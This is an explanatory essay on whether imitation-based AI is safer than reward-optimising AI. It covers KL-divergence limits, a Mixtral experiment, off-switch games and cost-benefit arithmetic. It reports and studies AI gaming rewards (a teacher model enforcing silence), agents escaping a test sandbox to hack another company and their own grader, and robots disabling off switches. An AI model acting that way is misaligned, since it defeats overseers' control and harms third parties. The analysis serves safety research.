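bits. K means the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the score, E is the event, and d is a small constant for the code that searches for good actions. The last term covers a number that tells the search when to stop, made from the target score v and the probability ξ that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far.

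Until the event occurs, the twin and the original make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them, and the twin keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. When the event occurs, the imitator assigns at least a small probability to a whole future of near-perfect optimisation. An optimising system can then switch to that future, adding at most about Δ bits of divergence over the rest of its life.

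If Δ were 300 bits, an imitator acting alone would follow this particular twin about once in 10⁹⁰ tries. An optimising system could follow it deliberately with a total KL divergence of 208 nats (units based on natural logarithms), or about 0.0002 nats per action over a million actions. The "cumbersome" models that Cohen and Hutter dismiss are harmless in an imitator because they carry almost no weight, but they become dangerous when an optimising system searches for them.

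More training data doesn't remove the problem, because Δ doesn't depend on the amount of data. With more data, more kinds of event have already happened, so the system has to wait for a new one. By Proposition 2, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened becomes more complicated over time, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing in your second month of life.

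Very short descriptions can pick out very distant events, which helps explain the result. "Step number ten to the power of ten billion" is only a few words long, and that step will be unprecedented. But no real machine will reach it, and the proposition doesn't imply that simple new events will happen soon. To argue that they will, Cohen and colleagues rely on experience, such as driverless cars that keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data.

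Theorem 1 shows that a modest limit still allows a near-optimal policy. To conclude that such a policy is harmful, we must also assume that the score is imperfect and that the only ways to get nearly the maximum are bad ones, such as taking control of the mechanism that awards the points. Under those assumptions, a limit loose enough to allow near-optimal behaviour is too loose to prevent harm.

Replacing KL divergence with a different measure of distance wouldn't help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let a system move almost 10% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even one that no human would take. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

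### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in a real model by having the language model Mixtral play both a teacher and a student in a written conversation. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning and left the student unchanged. After each reply from the student, a separate program rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that rating was the teacher's reward. Getting positive replies seems a reasonable goal for a teacher, but nobody would want a system to maximise it.

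Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model could not exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Ten nats are enough to switch to a pattern of behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and 20 nats are enough for one it would produce about once in 485 million.

With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the rating program scored its empty replies at 0.5. The teacher used much of its allowance early in the conversation to establish the silence, then needed almost none to continue it. It also stopped leaving blank lines between turns, which made room for more turns and therefore more rewards. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't force silence every time, but it used nearly all its allowance trying and often succeeded.

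Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Usually judged better | Usually judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat teacher and original model | Original, 88.7% | Original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and original model | Original, 84.7% | Original, 71.0% |
| 20-nat teacher and 10-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

More optimisation made the teacher worse each time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the teacher with the 10-nat limit was further from real people than that limit suggests. This would be the gap between imitator and human that the theory describes.

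When the conversation was longer but the total limit stayed the same, silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher hadn't learned to earn much reward. The silence was also unhelpful but far from catastrophic. Silence was probably the best way to earn reward here, but the researchers don't think that is why it was simple, so the experiment doesn't confirm the part of the theory that says near-perfect strategies are short to describe. The experiment still supports the claim that an optimising system can find a simple, inhuman pattern that its imitator hasn't fully ruled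 out. Here the pattern was to do nothing, so optimising systems can also fail by holding back.

### A remedy that sometimes has to ask

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with the cautious one described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it. As long as these include the true model of the chemist, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than she does. Any system within a given KL limit of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same limit of the chemist, so the optimising system can't open the valve if she never would.

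Cohen and colleagues replace the usual principle, "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". A cautious imitator rules out an action as long as there is a serious possibility that the chemist would refuse, whereas an ordinary imitator rules it out only once it knows that she would.

The leading models may disagree so much that the cautious imitator leaves little probability for any action. The optimising system must then be allowed to choose nothing, and ideally it would ask the chemist. In the earlier example of a bold and a cautious model of her, the cautious imitator gives "act" and "wait" a probability of only 0.1 each. A system that always chose for itself would use at least 1.6 nats (the natural logarithm of 1/0.2) on such a decision. With a lifetime limit of 20 nats, it could make at most twelve of these decisions before it had to start asking. Decisions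 on which the models agree can use none of the limit, so the system would use its allowance on novel tasks.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the system sometimes has to ask for help instead of acting, and they call the continuing need for human oversight a possibly significant drawback. Keeping a system close to human behaviour could also limit how far it surpasses people. They say they have "no roadmap to A+ performance", only one to performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

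Cohen and colleagues also can't test the remedy, because nobody knows how to approximate the cautious imitator with a practical amount of computing. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the leading models, and the system could use the lowest probability that any of the group assigned. But if the whole group missed the same possibility, the guarantee would fail without warning, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

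### When the demonstrators break into computers

Even a perfect imitator is guaranteed to avoid only things that its demonstrators never try to do. The guarantee wouldn't rule out breaking into computer systems, for example, if some demonstrators did that for a living.

Suppose a company trains 1,000 AI agents by reinforcement learning and tests their hacking abilities. It confines them to a simulated network, but they escape and break into another company's computers to look for information about how the test is scored.

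The attack alone wouldn't show which stage of training was responsible. Critics of optimising systems predict that such systems will seek better scores by unwanted means, which would point to the training on rewards. But if these agents first learned from human text, they might have picked up the habit there, since people also try to find out how their examiners award marks.

Whether a faithful imitator would do the same depends on whom it imitates. Professional security testers normally work under a written agreement about which systems they can attack, and could be prosecuted for going beyond it. An imitator of such people would probably stay within the agreed limits or stop to ask. Cohen listed hacking and phishing among the tasks that his imitators might do, so their training data would have to include skilled people doing both. If the data came from criminals, or didn't distinguish authorised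 work from crime, a faithful imitator might well attack.

Running many imitators makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If one tester in 10,000 would break the rules in that position, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 imitators of independently chosen testers would do so. People also sometimes join in when they see colleagues breaking a rule, and good imitators that could exchange messages would do the same. If all 1,000 imitated the same person, they might nearly all refuse or nearly all attack.

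An agent that discovers an unexpected way out of its test is in an unfamiliar situation. A careful employee would probably report it and wait for instructions. Deferring like this makes an imitator give up a lot on a new compound, but it could prevent an attack like this one if the designers chose careful employees to imitate and the imitator generalised well.

Nobody has built a large deferential imitator and compared it with an optimising system on the same tasks. The asking algorithm has run only in small simulations, and Mixtral, the imitator in the teacher experiment, had no way to ask questions. So nobody knows how much less often such an imitator would go beyond its instructions than an optimising system would.

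## Setting the cost against the safety gained

Without measured rates of disaster for either kind of system, nobody can calculate whether an imitator's caution is worth the value it gives up. Simple decision theory can still show how large the difference in risk would have to be for the caution to be worthwhile, and which of the missing numbers matters most.

### When handing over a decision pays

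In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a program that sorts things into categories should decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program should decline whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two categories and c set to 0.2. The program answers if either category is more than 80% likely. It doesn't have to estimate whether the probability is 88% or 96%, because it would give the same answer in both cases.

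The same reasoning applies to actions, so a system should defer when the expected loss from its best available action exceeds the loss from deferring. Suppose the chemist's assistant thinks a reaction has a 5% chance of destroying a sample worth 100, an expected loss of 5. Asking the chemist means a loss of 2 if she is in the next room and 20 if she is away at a conference, so the assistant should ask her in the first case and go ahead in the second. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the loss from declining vary from case to case.

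A deferential imitator doesn't follow this rule. Inherited deferral reproduces the chemist's waiting whether or not it made sense, and querying doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Designers could add Chow's rule, but it needs good probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed they were fully known, and that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors. Estimates are likely to be worst for a new compound. If the true chance of ruining the sample is 30%, an assistant that goes ahead accepts an expected loss of 30 to avoid a loss of 20.

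Chow's rule also sets the penalty for deferring without regard to how good the person's answer is. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the value of deferring depends on the person. A robot aims to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human allow or stop it. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the plan could be either good or bad.

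Suppose a robot's plan has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Acting at once is worth 40 on average. Waiting for a judge to approve or reject the plan is worth 70 if she is always right, because she stops every bad plan. If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth 60. If she is wrong 30% of the time, waiting is worth 40, the same as acting, and if she is any less reliable, the robot does better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

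Their formula for human error is less convincing for novel tasks, because it implies that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If the chemist is wrong 10% of the time when 100 units are at stake, she would be wrong about 45% of the time when 10 are at stake, and less than once in three billion decisions when 1,000 are. People may well take more care over important decisions, but they still won't know how an unknown compound will behave.

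Uncertainty can also make the robot defer too much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a balance, since a robot that is too unsure of what people want will keep asking and be too inefficient to be useful. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, a robot without any uncertainty will disable its off switch. Some uncertainty is therefore necessary, though not sufficient, to prevent this.

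The robot in this game is an optimising system that is uncertain about its goal. It stops asking when the human's answers become worthless, whereas an imitator that queries would keep asking a chemist who knows no more than it does, wasting her time. But a robot that decides for itself whose objections count may dismiss a correct one. A pure imitator avoids this source of error because it doesn't make that calculation.

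### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. A task is worth 100. An imitator completes it with probability 0.2 and an optimising system with probability 0.6, so the optimising system earns 40 more on average. The imitator has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe and the optimising system a 0.010 chance, which is 0.009 higher. The optimising system is the better choice only if

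cost of the catastrophe < (0.6 − 0.2) × 100 / 0.009 ≈ 4,444

or about 44 times the value of the task. If the task is a compound worth $1 million and the worst outcome is a $20 million fire, the laboratory should use the optimising system. If the worst outcome is an explosion that kills hundreds of people, it should use the imitator.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a catastrophe |
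|---|---|
| No change | 4,444 |
| The optimising system succeeds with probability 0.3 | 1,111 |
| The optimising system always succeeds | 8,889 |
| The imitator never succeeds | 6,667 |
| The imitator carries no risk at all | 4,000 |
| The task is worth 1,000 | 44,444 |
| The extra risk is 0.09 | 444 |
| The extra risk is 0.00009 | 444,444 |

Even an imitator that stalls on every novel task raises the break-even point only from 4,444 to 6,667. The objection to imitation concerns these losses on novel tasks, which can't change the answer much once the optimising system has a substantial extra risk. The estimate of that extra risk could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The harm from the catastrophe varies even more, from a damaged laboratory to the death of everyone.

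The important inputs are also the hardest to measure. A hundred trials would give a reasonable estimate of how often each system succeeds. But to show with 95% confidence that a system's chance of catastrophe is below 0.9%, testers would need about 330 trials without a catastrophe, and every trial would have to be realistic enough that the system behaved as it would outside the test. If the harm from a catastrophe were a million times the value of the task, the extra risk would have to be below 4 in 10 million, and confirming that would take about 7.5 million trials without a catastrophe.

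Repeating the task favours the imitator. Suppose the only harm from a catastrophe is that it ends all further work. The optimising system would last 100 tasks on average and earn 6,000, while the imitator would last 1,000 tasks and earn 20,000. The imitator would move ahead after about 340 tasks. A laboratory that needs one urgent result might reasonably choose differently from a company that plans to run the system for years.

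### What a delay costs

Suppose the value of a task halves every six hours, as it might in an emergency. A twelve-hour consultation then leaves a quarter of the value, so it is worthwhile only if it makes success more than four times as likely. An imitator with a 0.2 chance of succeeding alone would need a chance above 0.8 after consulting. If its chance alone is above 0.25, even certain success after consulting would not make up for the wait.

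Most research loses value much more slowly. If the value halves every six months, waiting twelve hours for advice loses about 0.2% of it, so even slightly useful advice is worth the wait. The value lost by routinely consulting therefore depends at least as much on the task's half-life as on its novelty.

Even a severe delay has a limited effect on the choice between systems. If the imitator in the example consults for twelve hours and learns nothing, its expected value falls from 20 to 5, and the break-even point rises from 4,444 to 6,111. The effect is larger if waiting can itself lead to a catastrophe. If the delay adds 0.005 to that risk, the imitator's total risk is 0.006, the difference between the systems shrinks to 0.004, and the break-even point rises to 13,750. The vaccine estimates are a reason to take that possibility seriously, since they imply that each month gained would have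 averted about a million deaths.

### When the task is to prevent a catastrophe

Successful alignment research would be valuable mainly because it would make a later AI catastrophe less likely. Suppose the chance of one is 10%, and a successful research project would reduce it to 5%. With the same success rates and risks as before, the total chance of catastrophe is:

imitator: 0.1% + 10% − 0.2 × 5% = 9.1%

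optimising system: 1.0% + 10% − 0.6 × 5% = 8.0%

In this case, choosing the safer researcher raises the total risk of catastrophe. The severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect the comparison, because it is the same on both sides. The optimising system gives the lower total risk if success would reduce the later risk by more than 2.25 percentage points. If success would reduce it by only 1 point, the total risk is 9.9% with the imitator and 10.4% with the optimising system, so the imitator is the safer choice.

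The comparison holds only if developers will build more powerful systems whether or not the safety research is done. If they would wait for the research, a slower researcher would delay the result without adding risk. The comparison also depends on people being able to recognise a failed project. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that AI research agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone, because alignment research includes many tasks that are hard to supervise. The paper is about a plan in which developers first build agents for empirical work, such as writing code and running experiments, and confirm that the agents aren't covertly pursuing goals of their own.

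In the example, the optimising system fails 40% of the time. Suppose each failure that everyone mistakes for a success adds 5 points to the later risk, because developers rely on it. If people mistook 55% of its failures for successes, the optimising system would lose its whole advantage over an imitator that got stuck. An imitator can also be confidently wrong. Its mistakes would be the kind human reviewers are used to looking for, but it would share any blind spots the reviewers have.

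Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who is very pessimistic about advanced AI, argued in 2022 that safe systems can't do enough to matter. He thought whoever first built a powerful AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Nobody had named a way to do that with an AI weak enough to be safe, and he saw no reason to think such a way existed. He also doubted that training on human words alone could produce a powerful system, since words show only the surface of human thought. Such training might work if the system came to contain an intelligence that figured people out, but then the system would no longer really be imitating them.

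In a published reply, Christiano disagreed that any single act had to be decisive. He expected AI to become very useful for alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous, and thought many smaller contributions could add up. In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky granted that imitating human thought could produce powerful systems, but expected the result to be an optimiser that imitates people as a means to something else. Christiano answered that the important question is whether this happens before or after the systems surpass people. He thought the language models of the time reproduced human planning but did not yet use planning of their own to work out how to imitate people.

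AI systems did valuable new mathematics in 2026 without causing a catastrophe, which supports Christiano on one point. But those systems weren't pure imitators, and nobody has shown similar results on the conceptual parts of alignment. The safety margin may also be narrow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July could take over the whole internet.

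Even if Yudkowsky is right, using an optimising system may not be justified. Suppose an imitator has no chance of doing the necessary research, while an optimising system has a 0.6 chance of success and a 0.5 chance of causing a catastrophe. To justify the attempt, successful research would have to lower the later risk of catastrophe by more than 83 percentage points. On those numbers neither system is much use, and the sensible choice is to build neither until something better is available.

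Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, is more hopeful about what AI can contribute. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that there is a real chance of automating this research safely but many ways to fail. His milestone is an AI that matches top human experts at alignment research. A faithful imitator of those experts would meet it by definition, and many fast copies could do far more work than the experts themselves. Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is easier to automate because it is easier to evaluate, and that it could help people make progress on the harder conceptual questions.

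Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* also describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety a great deal but not capable enough to overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. Yudkowsky in effect denies that a large enough sweet spot exists. An imitator would be more likely than an optimising system to stay inside it, but might not be useful enough to reach it. Cohen and colleagues accept a similar limit by aiming only for decently superhuman performance. Whether that is enough depends on how hard alignment is.

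### How much delay developers say they would accept

AI companies have recently accepted delays for safety, which gives some idea of how much slowness they would tolerate. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned run, and that stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research. OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, much of the work on OpenAI's Astra model was still suspended in mid-August, with no date for resuming it.

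In September Amodei called for slower progress without a halt to training. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

The follow-up also contained firmer commitments. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The company put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" because leading American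 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Critics think these delays are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström assumes that six more generations of models might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the lower end of Amodei's year or two. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement.

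An imitator that added six weeks to a project would cause about as much delay as Anthropic has already accepted voluntarily. One that added five years to alignment research would cause far more than any developer has offered to accept alone. But companies limit the delay they will accept mostly because they fear losing to competitors, so those limits are weak evidence of how much delay harms everyone else. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it can't tell whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Developers might accept a much slower system if their rivals had to use one too.

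The pauses also show that optimising systems are less convenient than the worked comparison implied, though none of these companies has proposed replacing its models with imitators. Suppose safeguards and delays reduce the optimising system's expected value from 60 to 50 and its chance of catastrophe from 0.010 to 0.005. Its advantage over the imitator falls from 40 to 30, but the extra risk falls from 0.009 to 0.004, so the break-even point rises to 7,500. Precautions that slow an optimising system can therefore still strengthen the case for using it, provided they reduce the risk.

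### An imitator by default

A laboratory could use an imitator for most work and keep optimising systems for narrow tasks whose results someone can check before relying on them. In the earlier invented example, an assistant lost 250 of 345 units by deferring on five novel decisions worth 50 each. If the laboratory could check the results of three of those five, and an optimising system had a 60% chance of succeeding at each, using it for only those three, or 3% of all decisions, would recover 90 units on average, which is 36% of the loss.

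Mathematics fits this arrangement well because Lean can check a proof whatever method produced it. Software with thorough tests fits fairly well, as do the measurable parts of alignment research if researchers guard against misleading scores.

The check has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose an optimising system produces 1,000 answers, of which one is right, and the check wrongly accepts 1% of the others. About ten wrong answers will be accepted as well as the right one, so an accepted answer has only about a 9% chance of being correct. A human referee with a 1% error rate is very good by ordinary standards, but wouldn't be reliable enough here.

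Checking the answer also doesn't control how the system gets it. Amodei notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to break into the program that graded them. A laboratory would need to confine the optimising system as well, for example with an offline library and no internet connection. That is practical for a mathematician's assistant, but a chemist's assistant has to run reactions, and some of the damage might happen before there is a result to check.

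One way round this is to let the optimising system suggest reaction conditions and have the imitator decide whether to try them. The chemist's habits would then govern everything that happens in the laboratory, while the optimising system could suggest ideas she wouldn't think of. But if she would refuse to run a reaction whose rationale she didn't understand, the imitator would refuse too, and the laboratory would lose some of the best suggestions. People would probably also do better to write the rule for which tasks go to the optimising system in advance, because an imitator of a cautious manager might send it hardly any.

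Some valuable tasks, such as conceptual alignment research and choosing which problem to study, don't meet the condition at all. A new vaccine can be checked, but the check takes months, so an optimising system could speed up the design, but most of the wait would remain. In an emergency like the Manchester bombing, a commander learns whether sending the crews in was right only after sending them or after it is too late to do so.
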